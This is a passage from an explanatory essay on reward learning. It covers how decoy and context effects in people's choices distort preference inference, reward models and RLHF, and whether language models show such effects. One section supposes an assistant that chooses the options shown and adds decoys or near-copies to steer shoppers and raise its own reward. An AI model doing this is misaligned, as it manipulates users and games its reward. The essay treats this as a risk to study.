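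People easily reject the absurd accounts because they share normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption, that people mostly choose what they want, counts against the last two accounts of Dana but not the first two. If anything, it favours the second account, in which she makes no systematic mistakes.

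### Naming the bias in advance

One response is to tell the learner which biases to look for. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to rewards available soon. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

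Their learner was given the routes a simulated person took to lunch on a small map. It jointly estimated her tastes, her beliefs about which restaurants were open, how strongly she discounted future rewards and how random her choices were. In one test, she ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, and the learner assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café. A version of the model without discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise.

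Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is weak evidence of a majority, but it suggests that many people do more than count visits. The best clue was probably her choice of a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut shop. Dana would provide similar evidence if she avoided shelves with decoys or asked her assistant to hide them, but she would have to notice the decoys first.

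When Evans and colleagues defined her preference as what she wanted before discounting, they decided that giving in to doughnuts is a mistake. The learner did not discover this. The decoy term in the correcting view involves a similar decision.

### Learning the bias from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could infer demonstrators' biases from their behaviour. Simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. A neural network learned to imitate their planning, and the learner used this network to infer the rewards.

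To get around the impossibility result, the researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true rewards in some tasks. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward an agent would earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

Models that assumed perfect planning earned 67% on average, and those that assumed random errors earned 80%. Models that learned the planner earned about 90% when rewards were known in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, and about 86% when no rewards were known but the network started near optimal planning. The network planned imprecisely, though. When the demonstrators were perfect, the network trained on known rewards earned 87%, compared with 98% for an exact planning model. The exact model earned only 9% when the demonstrators' choices were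 partly random.

A learner can find an account that predicts demonstrators' behaviour well but is useless as a guide to what they want. When the network did not start near optimal planning, the learner earned less than 3% of the maximum reward. Yet it predicted perfect demonstrators' moves in new grids 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that did start there.

For decoys, the assumption of known rewards is more promising. A designer could measure how far decoys move Dana's choices among gambles when she wants the highest expected value, then subtract the same amount from her choices of beer. But this assumes that decoys affect her equally in both settings, whereas Huber and colleagues found a much smaller effect for lotteries than for televisions. A designer could instead measure the effect on products more like beer, such as wine, but would not know which wines Dana values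 most.

### When a bias reveals more

Biases don't always make a person's values harder to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated several kinds of biased chooser in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. For every kind except one based on loss aversion, there was at least one setting of the bias where a learner with a correct model of the chooser could infer more about the reward than it could from a perfectly rational chooser.

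The same result held in a driving simulation. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they valued speed. Drivers who planned three steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour revealed more about their preferences. With four possible preferences, a learner could gain at most 1.39 nats of information. It gained 0.70 nats from the drivers who planned three steps ahead and 0.004 from those who planned seven.

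A decoy could work the same way. If Dana slightly prefers B and is immune to decoys, her purchases at fixed prices show only that she prefers B. Suppose instead that decoys influence her by known amounts, and that she still buys B when A's decoy is worth 10 cents to A, but switches when it is worth 15. Then she values B more by between 10 and 15 cents. (Varying the prices would reveal the same thing without decoys.)

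This works only if the learner has the right model. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated systematic biases as random noise, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed noise. That is encouraging for decoys, provided the learner knows which option a decoy favours.

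Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody knows people's true reward functions. Researchers who tested the method on people would have to infer these functions first, and a mistaken theory of bias could distort both the inference and the test.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) changes how rational the learner assumes an annotator is, and finds that this improves reward learning even when bias is detected imperfectly. It also warns that a language model would risk paternalism by overruling what people explicitly say. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling people's errors assume people choose in a fixed way, and instead studies a person who is still learning. This matters for decoys because frequent wine buyers showed little or no decoy effect.

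### Inferring what a person overlooked

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer which parts of a scene a driver tends to ignore. In their model, a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that leaves out some objects. A driver who ignores ice may cross it, slip and hit a parked car despite having no preference for ice.

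The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits of attention and estimated those habits from 125 trips each. They recovered the tendencies to ignore ice and traffic cones well, but not the tendency to ignore parked cars, because hitting a parked car is so bad an outcome that drivers attended to parked cars whatever their habits. The method also worked for 215 simulated drivers in ten scenes from real traffic, with about 12 minutes of driving from each.

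Banerjee and colleagues also tried to explain one driver who ignored ice as someone who enjoyed driving on it. The best-fitting simulated driver was too erratic and mostly visited one of two ice patches, whereas the original driver had visited both about equally often. So a bias and a taste can predict different behaviour if the learner considers only simple tastes, but a sufficiently detailed taste for particular patches at particular moments could still fit. They also assumed that the learner knew the driver's goals, whereas the learner is still trying to find Dana's, and they have not yet tested the method on people.

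### The same problem in language-model judges

Developers often use language models to judge pairs of answers, and many of these judges favour longer or more elaborate answers. A common remedy is to add a term for elaboration to the Bradley–Terry model, then subtract its effect. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot determine the size of that term.

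Suppose answer i has quality θᵢ, xᵢ is 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if not, and c is the judge's bias towards elaboration. The judge's choices depend only on the total, θᵢ + cxᵢ. For any number d, replacing θᵢ with θᵢ + dxᵢ and c with c − d leaves every total unchanged. An elaborate answer with a total of 1.5 might have a quality of 1 and a bonus of 0.5 from the judge's bias, or a quality of 0.5 and a bonus of 1.

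In 48 sets of real judges' verdicts, the comparisons contained 0.0000 nats of evidence about the split between values and bias, even when the researchers collected 26 times as many comparisons. The "corrected" scores therefore depended on a prior assumption that elaboration is unrelated to quality. That assumption was false for a set of machine-written summaries, where longer summaries tended to be better, and correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

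Comparing a short and an elaborate version of the same content solved the statistical problem, providing 172.7 nats of evidence with 40 pieces of content. But this design requires the two versions to be equally good. The researchers could ensure that by adding only empty elaboration, whereas in ordinary writing an explanation may be part of what makes an answer good.

The equivalent design is to show Dana the same two beers beside different decoys. If each beer is worth the same to her on every shelf, any change in her choices is a distortion. The change is evidence of bias only under that assumption, which is false under the second account of Dana.

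Experiments also cannot detect every bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who learn from misperceived outcomes. Suppose Dana enjoys a beer 80% of the time but registers only three-quarters of those good experiences. Her purchases will look like those of an unbiased person who enjoys it 60% of the time. Giving users a run of bad outcomes can expose confirmation bias, because a biased user keeps choosing the same option. It can fail for a fixed bias like Dana's, because she and the unbiased person both register every bad outcome. Similarly, swapping decoys would not reveal a bias towards cheap beer that affects her equally on every shelf.

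### What other kinds of data add

Counterbalancing the decoys, so that each beer's decoy appears equally often, lets us measure how much the menu affects Dana's choices. Treating the average of those choices as Dana's value assumes, as the correcting view does, that the decoys are equally strong and that the midpoint between their effects is neutral.

Response times can show how strong a preference is. In the drift diffusion model, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of two options, which happens faster when one is clearly better. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, estimate preferences by dividing the average choice, coded as 1 or −1, by the average response time. If Dana always picks B over each of two rivals, her choices don't show which rival is closer to B in value. If she takes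 two seconds against the first and five against the second, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.2, so the second is closer. The researchers trained their model on 100 of each person's choices between payments at different times. It mispredicted 6% of the 40 further choices per person and did better than a model without response times.

But if Dana quickly picks B when its decoy is present, the decoy may have made B worth more to her, or it may have made the decision easier. The model assumes that speed reflects value. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, response times were correlated with mistakes, so speed may help identify doubtful choices, but the researchers still needed people's own judgments to establish which choices were mistakes.

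Records of where Dana looks can show whether she ever checked A's rating. Echenique and colleagues describe an extension of the drift diffusion model in which evidence builds up differently depending on which option the person is looking at. A designer could use it to estimate what Dana would choose if she looked at everything equally. That assumes equal attention is the right standard, but she may look at prices more because she cares more about them. The same problem affects any attempt to keep the attention weights in MDFT.

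Stated judgments are the most direct evidence of whether a choice was an error, but the designer has to assume that people understand what they are judging and that their later opinion should override their earlier choice. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when prompted, so someone who leaves a choice unchanged does not necessarily endorse it. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose. Dana could say what ten rating points are worth to her before seeing any shelf, so the decoy could not influence her answer.

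Looking inside the decision process helps only if we can interpret it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may think she has the better hand and want to win, or think she has the worse one and want to flatter her opponent by losing. We could tell which if the program behind her decision contained a variable that clearly stood for her chance of winning, but nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

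### What would settle it for decoys

An experiment could combine these kinds of evidence by studying people who, like Dana, buy B when B's decoy is on the shelf and A when A's decoy is. After each purchase, the researchers would remove the decoy and offer a free exchange. They would also let people pay a few cents to keep a decoy on the shelf or have it removed. Finally, they would show each person both purchases together and ask which beer they wanted from each shelf.

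If most people wanted the same beer from both shelves once they saw their purchases together, and would not pay to keep a decoy, designers would have good reason to treat the effect as a bias. If people paid to keep the decoys and stood by both purchases, it would be more plausible that their values depend on the menu. Someone who kept B after its decoy was removed may have learned something from the decoy, or may just not have bothered to exchange B. The results could also differ between people, in which case an assistant could treat those people differently.

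These conclusions depend on giving second thoughts more weight than first choices. No amount of choice data can justify that, because an exchange or a payment is another choice and can be explained in as many ways as the original purchase. Dana might want B at the shelf, then want to look consistent when a researcher shows her both receipts. Choice data also can't show which shelf is neutral, or reveal a bias that affects every shelf equally. If Dana has seen both purchases and still has no view about which beer is better, there may be no difference in value for further data to find.

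## What happens when reward learning ignores or copies the effects

Developers who train reward models rarely try to separate people's values from their biases. Any effect that the set of options shown had on people's choices therefore ends up in the reward model's scores, and developers then train a language model to score highly.

### How a minority's message can win

Xu and colleagues describe a case in which this reverses a majority's preference. Suppose 60% of people want one kind of message, 40% want another, and everyone is indifferent between messages of their preferred kind. Annotators see two messages of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. The majority splits evenly between its two messages, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The logit model can match these shares only by scoring the minority's message higher than each of the majority's, by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29.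 If annotators saw one message of each kind, the split would be 60 to 40, and the majority's message would score higher by about 0.41.

Optimising a language model for such scores makes the error much larger. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, a model that began by writing the majority's preferred kind of message 80% of the time ended up almost always writing the minority's. They prove that, given enough data, this happens whenever the majority's share of people is smaller than the average share of its preferred messages in lists that contain both kinds. For this starting model, that average is 66% in lists of four, so the trained model writes what the minority prefers even when the majority is 60% or 65% of people. In pairs the average is half, so the trained model writes what the majority prefers. When a starting model already writes mostly what people want, training on longer lists is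 therefore more likely to reverse that.

Xu and colleagues also tested this with real text, using a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, instructing it to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. They trained one reward model on 800 pairs, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and another on 800 lists of four, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

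The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both formats. On new pairs, the reward model trained on pairs chose the preferred answer about 70% of the time, while the one trained on lists did so less than 50% of the time, worse than guessing. As before, three similar answers that share 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% that goes to the single short answer.

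As in the pet example, the failure comes from near-duplicates, not from dominated decoys, and each simulated annotator could have had perfectly steady tastes.

### The same error with a decoy

A decoy can produce a similar error in the opposite direction. If every list in the training data contains B's decoy, the learner scores B above A by ln(58/40), or 0.37, even though people who see only A and B are evenly split.

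A gap of that size may look harmless, but training can magnify it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard formula for the language model that results from ideal training:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(βr(y)).

Here π₀(y) is how often the original model writes answer y, r(y) is the answer's score, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. The table shows how often the trained model would write B instead of A if the original model wrote them equally often and they were really tied.

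| Source of the fitted gap | Gap | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.37 | 59% | 87% | 98% |
| As large as with Rath and colleagues' star shapes | 0.14 | 54% | 67% | 81% |
| As large as with the cheaper supermarket wines | 0.08 | 52% | 60% | 69% |

So even a weak decoy effect could matter if it always favored the same kind of option. If A's decoy appeared as often as B's and was equally strong, the errors would cancel. But they may not cancel when a language model writes the lists. Suppose it writes brief answers reliably but often leaves a step out of its detailed ones. Good detailed answers would then regularly appear beside worse detailed answers that act as decoys, while good brief answers would seldom have a decoy. If annotators respond to decoys in text, the reward model would learn to prefer detail for a reason unrelated to its usefulness.

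### What labelling in pairs prevents

Collecting pairs keeps a third answer out of each comparison, but it doesn't keep decoys out of the fitted scores.

Halpern and colleagues explain why. If every answer can have its own score and the data are unlimited, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by how often each one beats a randomly drawn rival. This is essentially a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's rank therefore depends on which rivals are in the data.

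Suppose annotators compare each pair of A, B and B's decoy equally often. They split evenly between A and B, and choose B over its decoy 98% of the time, but they choose A over the decoy only 70% of the time because some of them like the decoy's low price.

| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 39% |
| A over the decoy | 70% | 81% |
| B over the decoy | 98% | 87% |

The fit puts B ahead of A by about 0.45, a larger gap than the one from lists with the decoy. B wins because it beats a bad beer more reliably than A does. The menu influenced nobody's choices in this example. Adding A's decoy to the data in the same way would restore the tie.

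Some pairs in a dataset also come from longer rankings. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, note that OpenAI collected rankings of several answers for InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, and converted each ranking into all the pairs it implied. If an annotator ranked B above A with B's decoy in view, the resulting record for A and B would look exactly like an ordinary comparison of the two.

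Xu and colleagues suggest that converting list choices into pairs might make reward learning more robust. Whether it helps depends on what annotators report. If they name only their favourite, and the developer records it as beating each of the others, the minority's message beats each majority message 40 times for every 30 times it loses. The fitted gap is ln(4/3) again. If annotators rank all three messages, the majority ranks both of its own above the minority's, so each majority message correctly beats the minority's by 60 to 40. Full rankings therefore solve the duplicate problem but not the decoy problem, because annotators still see the decoy while ranking.

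Earlier comparisons may also influence later ones. An annotator who has just read an answer that stops halfway may be more impressed by the next complete one. She may also come to like the style of a good answer partly because it beat a clumsy one, and carry that preference into the next task. In the experiment described earlier, choosing from a menu with a decoy affected people's later compromise choices, which makes this kind of carryover plausible, but the experiment used products rather than text. Showing comparisons in random order would stop such effects from consistently favouring one kind of answer.

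Some training methods fail even with perfect pairwise data. Inclusive learning, which Xu and colleagues also analyse, scores a message by the model's own probability of writing it. Suppose there are 10 ways to write what the majority wants and 100 equivalent ways to write what the minority wants. To match a 60–40 split, each majority message should be 1.5 times as likely as each minority message. But there are ten times as many minority messages, so the model writes one of them 87% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

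Developers still have reasons to collect choices from lists rather than pairs. According to Halpern and colleagues, under suitable assumptions, best-of-three choices can reveal much more than pairwise choices about how preferences vary in a population. Tang and Feng trained language models directly on the best answer, or the best two, from lists of up to five. On one benchmark, their best version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct beat the reference answers 53% of the time, compared with 40% for a version trained with a standard pairwise method. But all of the labels came from a reward model that scored each answer separately, so they could not contain context effects. The result therefore doesn't show how well the method would work with people's choices.

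### Giving near-copies less weight

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a remedy for duplicate answers. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy takes most of its share from the answer it resembles, so together the two have roughly the weight that the original had alone. The learner then fits the Bradley–Terry model as usual, but weights each comparison by the product of the two answers' weights.

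They prove that their method is robust to near-copies and that the standard method is not. With their method, for any tolerance, however small, there is a distance such that adding a new answer within that distance of an old one changes every existing score by no more than the tolerance. The new answer's score is also within the tolerance of the old one's. The proof assumes that people's preferences change gradually across the space and that every pair is compared enough times to measure how often each answer wins.

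To illustrate the method, Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, the romantic descriptions scored highest at first, but the artistic ones scored highest after near-copies were added to the data. With the weighted method, the scores hardly changed. They say this one case doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

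The guarantee also depends on what counts as close. Halpern and colleagues point out that the designer no longer has to find the duplicates but still has to choose the space and the distance measure. That choice is especially difficult for decoys. An answer with one wrong number may be very close to the correct version in a space built from the wording, yet people who notice the error will judge the two very differently. This violates the assumption that preferences change gradually.

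In the example with three pairs, suppose B and its decoy share one half of the space and A has the other half. The weighted fit then puts B ahead by about 0.31 instead of 0.45. Giving less weight to comparisons with the decoy reduces its influence but doesn't remove it.

Another approach, the maximal lottery, uses no scores. It chooses answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would be preferred to it on average. In the same example, A and B tie and the decoy loses to both, so any mixture of A and B is a maximal lottery and the decoy gives neither an advantage. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the result either, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. If a decoy influenced the annotators while they were comparing A with B, the lottery would reflect that influence.

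### Scores that depend on the list

A designer can also keep the scores but let each option's score depend on the other options in the list. Pfannschmidt and colleagues built two such models. One gives each option a base score and adds the average support it receives from each of the others. In their example, option a gets support of 0.7 from b, 0.5 from c and 0.1 from d, while b gets 0.2 from a, 0.8 from c and 0.9 from d. With base scores of zero, a beats b by 0.60 to 0.50 when c is the third option, but b beats a by 0.55 to 0.40 when d replaces c. Their other model averages the list into a summary and scores each option against it, which takes much less computation for long lists.

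Later models also add context terms to a base score. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* limits these terms to the effect of one option on another, which makes them easier to estimate and interpret. *DeepHalo* can add the joint effects of two or more options, up to a number the designer chooses. It predicted hotel bookings and travel choices better than models with fixed scores. In one dataset of shopping trips, adding joint effects of more than two options improved the fit very little. The data came from ordinary choices rather than experiments, so some of the apparent context effects may come from differences between the people who saw each list.

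A designer who fits such a model must still choose which part of the score to train the language model to maximize. *DeepHalo* points out that choices alone do not determine the base scores and context terms separately. This complicates using the base score, even though it may seem suited to a chatbot that gives one answer and so has no list. Only certain differences between options can be recovered. When a list contains just two options, the recoverable difference is the one implied by choices between them. The method therefore treats the two-option menu as neutral by definition, so the earlier doubts about neutral menus apply to it too.

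### When the assistant writes the menu

Copying raises a further problem when the assistant decides which options people see. Suppose it shows shoppers a list of beers and earns one point whenever someone picks B. With only A and B, it earns 0.50 points per shopper. If it adds B's decoy, it earns 0.58, even though B is the same beer at the same price. To earn as much without the decoy, the assistant would have to make B better by 0.32 on the logit scale, perhaps by finding it at a lower price.

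Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, study mathematically which extra options will make a target item the favourite, among the original options, of as many people as possible. If everyone's choices obey IIA, no addition can help, because it leaves each person's odds between the original options unchanged. Additions can help when there are context effects. When there are two original options and each addition affects everyone in the same way, it is best to add every option that helps the target more than its rival.

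In more general cases, finding the best set of additions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large problem. This gives shoppers little protection, because a seller who wants to sell more of B needs only a decoy that works, not the best set.

A fixed-score reward model would predict that adding the decoy lowers B's share from 50% to 49%, so an assistant that used it to plan would leave the decoy out. A model that includes the context effect would predict a rise to 58%. The more accurate model would therefore enable a planning assistant to manipulate people. But an assistant that learns by trial and error could find the decoy without either model. With about 600 shoppers per list, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 50% to 58% at the 5% significance level.

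An assistant can also influence the result by adding near-copies. In Xu and colleagues' example, it could put the minority's message first by adding a second message of the majority's kind. The minority's message would keep its 40% share, but the leading majority message would fall from 60% to 30%. This could matter in an existing use that Xu and colleagues mention, where a language model suggests replies to a customer-service worker and then learns from the one the worker picks, because the model also controls which replies compete with each other.

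The incentive can arise even if the assistant has no favourite. Suppose its reward is the in-context score of whatever the shopper picks. If A and B have base scores of 0 and the decoy raises B to 0.37, the average score per shopper rises from 0 to about 0.16, even counting the few who pick the decoy. The assistant would then do best to put decoys beside everything. But the choices fit equally well if B stays at 0, the decoy lowers A to −0.37, and the decoy's own score is lower by the same amount. The average then falls to −0.22, and the assistant would do best to avoid decoys. Choice data cannot show which account is right, so an assistant rewarded in this way would be acting on an arbitrary convention.

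### Rating options one at a time

A designer could avoid this by having people rate each option on its own and using the rating of whatever the shopper picks as the assistant's reward. A decoy can't raise B's rating if the raters never see it. If A and B have the same rating, the assistant gets no extra reward for moving people from one to the other.

The assistant can still gain from adding a decoy when the ratings differ. Suppose raters give A 6 out of 10, B 7 and the decoy 4, while this shop's customers split evenly between A and B. The assistant's reward averages 6.50 points per shopper with two beers on the list and 6.54 with the decoy. The incentive to add the decoy is much weaker and now favours the beer that raters like more, but the decoy still leads some shoppers away from the beer they would otherwise have picked. To remove the incentive, the designer would also have to stop the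 assistant from choosing the list to increase its own reward, for example by using a fixed rule to decide which beers appear.

Separate ratings also lose information. One person's 7 may be another's 5, and as the tests of annotator consistency showed, the same person may give the same answer quite different ratings. A comparison avoids some of this because one person judges both answers at the same time. People who see one option alone may also overlook a quality that is hard to judge without a comparison, as when the employers offered more to the programmer with 10 programs than to the one with 70. If Howes and colleagues are right that comparisons improve uncertain estimates, ratings made without them will also be less accurate.

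Separate ratings also cannot represent values that depend on the menu. The polite guest would rate an apple above a pear, so an assistant that relied on his ratings would take the last apple for him. A similar problem arises when an assistant has to offer several options at once. Suppose it can show two messages to the population in which 60% want one kind and 40% want the other. The two highest-rated messages will both be the kind the majority wants, which leaves 40% of people with nothing they want, whereas showing one of each would suit everyone.

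## Whether language models and reward models show the effects

Language models now do some of the judging that human annotators used to do, and some act as shoppers. Whether one of these systems can show a context effect depends first on whether it processes the options separately or together. An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, so adding a decoy to the list cannot change how it ranks the other responses. A language model given the whole list in one prompt can change its ranking, because each option can affect how the model processes the others.

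A reward model can still carry over a context effect from its training data, as the learner trained only on shelves with B's decoy did. One way to detect this is to train one reward model on lists with B's decoy and another on lists with A's, then compare their scores for A and B. Adding decoys to the lists a trained model scores would not reveal the effect. Direct tests for such carryover appear to be rare. Xu and colleagues' experiment with answers about Oppenheimer comes close, but it used simulated annotators, and near-duplicates instead of dominated decoys. Most of the evidence concerns models that read several options at once.

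### Phones, frying pans and job candidates

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), an early study, tested whether the decoy effect in language models grew after RLHF or after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. The researchers had models choose a phone, frying pan, car or property from options described by price and, for example, a quality rating. They then added a decoy and measured how much more often each model chose the target. A score of 0.20 means a rise of 20 percentage points.

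| Model | Training after pretraining | Expensive target | Cheap target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | None | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction tuning | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instruction tuning and RLHF | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| T5 | None | +0.02 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | −0.18 | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Mistral | None | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
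| Mistral-Instruct | Instruction tuning | +0.24 | −0.03 | +0.11 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or strengthens human-like biases, but the decoy results are less clear. Only three of the eight scores for tuned models are above zero. The average in the last column is a better guide than either score alone, because a general shift towards expensive products would raise one score and lower the other. This average rises with tuning in all three families, but mostly from below zero to about zero.

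The negative scores probably have little to do with decoys. The untuned GPT-3 model picked the last option almost every time. Since the researchers used every order of the options, such a model picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −0.17 even if it ignores the decoy. Tuning that only taught the model to read the options would move this score towards zero. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 for a different reason. It chose the expensive product nearly 100% of the time without a decoy, so adding one could only lower that share.

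GPT-4 showed the clearest sign of an attraction effect, scoring 0.38 for expensive targets and 0.05 for cheap ones, an average of about 0.2. The study had no untuned version of GPT-4 to compare it with.

Other researchers soon found decoy effects outside shopping. Liu and He (2024) found one in models that assessed medical information, and Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) found one in models that chose between job candidates. Warning the models in the hiring study about the effect did not remove it. The chatbot in BIT's experiment also identified the decoy correctly but still recommended the option the decoy favoured, so information about decoys doesn't seem to protect a model from them.

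In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) tested several GPT models for the similarity, attraction, compromise and repulsion effects. They found all four, although the pattern across different added options differed slightly from the human one. The set of options also influenced the models' answers when they gave suggestions or listed pros and cons, which is closer to how people use chatbots. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), language models played drivers choosing between toll roads. An inferior road attracted little traffic but increased traffic on the road that dominated it.

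### Digital twins of 501 people

A digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular person would, based on information about that person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made twins by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. In one of their 19 studies, 501 people and their twins chose printers, televisions and phone plans. Each made one choice between two options, one choice with an attraction decoy and one choice with a compromise decoy. The researchers wrote new product descriptions, so GPT-4.1 could not have seen them in training.

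The people showed the attraction effect, but their twins did not. Neither group showed the usual compromise effect. The people showed none on average, although those who took longer to choose did, and the twins showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. One reason may be that the twins chose the target far more often than people did overall, which left decoys little room to raise its share.

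The twins weren't much better at matching the individuals they stood for. With two options, a twin made the same choice as its person 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The match rate was 59% with an attraction decoy and 55% with a compromise decoy. Peng and colleagues compare these two rates with the 33% that guessing among three options would give. That benchmark is too low for the attraction menu, because guessing between the other two options would be right about half of the time if people rarely picked the decoy.

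Another of the 19 studies suggests why models sometimes seem more human than this. It tested default effects, the tendency to keep whichever option applies if one does nothing. One question repeated a well-known organ donation experiment word for word, and the other was a modified question about energy suppliers. The people showed a default effect only for energy, while their twins showed a large one for organ donation and no significant one for energy. When the default was to be a donor, 88% of the twins stayed donors, compared with 61% of the people. The twins had reproduced the published result instead of the behaviour of the people they represented. A model that shows a decoy effect on a famous question may also be reproducing a published result.

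If the consumer-protection agency imagined earlier had used these twins as its simulated shoppers, it would have approved price lists that mislead the public.

### A pre-registered test with 299,463 calls

The largest test concerns Jev, a commercial model that receives a text, a question and a list of options, then returns a probability for each option. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Jev labeled banking questions, other customer requests and news stories. For each text, the researchers measured the odds between the correct label and the wrong label that Jev rated highest, then added a third label.

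They report the change in nats, the units of the natural logarithm of the odds. The decoys in the running example shift the odds by 0.37 nats. A shift of 0.20 nats turns an even split into 55% to 45%, and a shift of 0.52 turns it into 63% to 37%. The table covers the banking questions and customer requests. Its second column gives the typical size of the shift regardless of direction (the root mean square, with random variation between calls removed). The last column gives the average shift, in which movements in opposite directions cancel.

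| Added label | Typical size | Average shift towards the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

Every kind of added label changed the odds, even news topics that received at most 0.1% of the probability. The change matched the similarity effect, since a label similar to the wrong one took probability mainly from the wrong one and so raised the correct label's odds. An attraction effect would have raised the wrong label's odds.

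This doesn't show that Jev is immune to attraction decoys. The added labels were similar to existing ones, but they weren't worse on attributes that Jev could compare, in the way that the 40-rated beer is worse than B. Rajput and colleagues leave dominated decoys and compromise options to future work. Their task also had correct answers, whereas Dana's choice of beer may not have one.

The shifts seldom changed Jev's decision. They come from the quarter or so of texts on which both labels had a real chance. Across all the banking questions, adding a label other than a paraphrase changed the top choice 5–6% of the time, while repeating a call changed it about 1% of the time. The shifts matter more to someone who acts only when a probability passes a threshold, since a shift of 0.3 nats can move a probability of 70% to as low as 63% or as high as 76%.

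Violating IIA was partly the right response when the researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong answer. The correct label had a probability of 66% before the addition. Under IIA, this should have fallen to about 49%, because the wrong answer now appeared twice, but it fell only to 64%. Jev treated the two wordings largely as one answer. It did not treat them as fully equivalent, though, since the paraphrase received only about a third of their combined probability.

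*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a similar instability in a language model's answers to a survey. Asked how important family is, the model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important", odds of 12 to 1. If the option "not at all important", which had received very little, is removed, the figures might become 75% and 15%, or 5 to 1. Here "not very important" gains by becoming the end of the scale, which is the opposite of a compromise effect.

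### Longer lists and separate questions

When unrelated labels were added to the list, the typical shift in Jev's odds rose from 0.26 nats with four options to 1.02 nats with 255. With 255 options, the odds moved against the correct label by 0.31 nats on average, and accuracy fell from 85% to 81%.

A smaller model, Laya, moved the other way. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) found that each doubling of the number of options raised Laya's odds of the correct answer against a fixed rival by 0.24 to 2.07 nats. They did not control how similar the added options were to that rival, so some of the rise may be a similarity effect. Either way, a correction for long lists based on one model could make the other model's probabilities worse.

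Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label almost eliminated the problem. No added label then moved the ratio between the two "yes" probabilities by more than about 0.02 nats. But taking the label with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than letting Jev choose from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69% with separate questions and 85% with the list.

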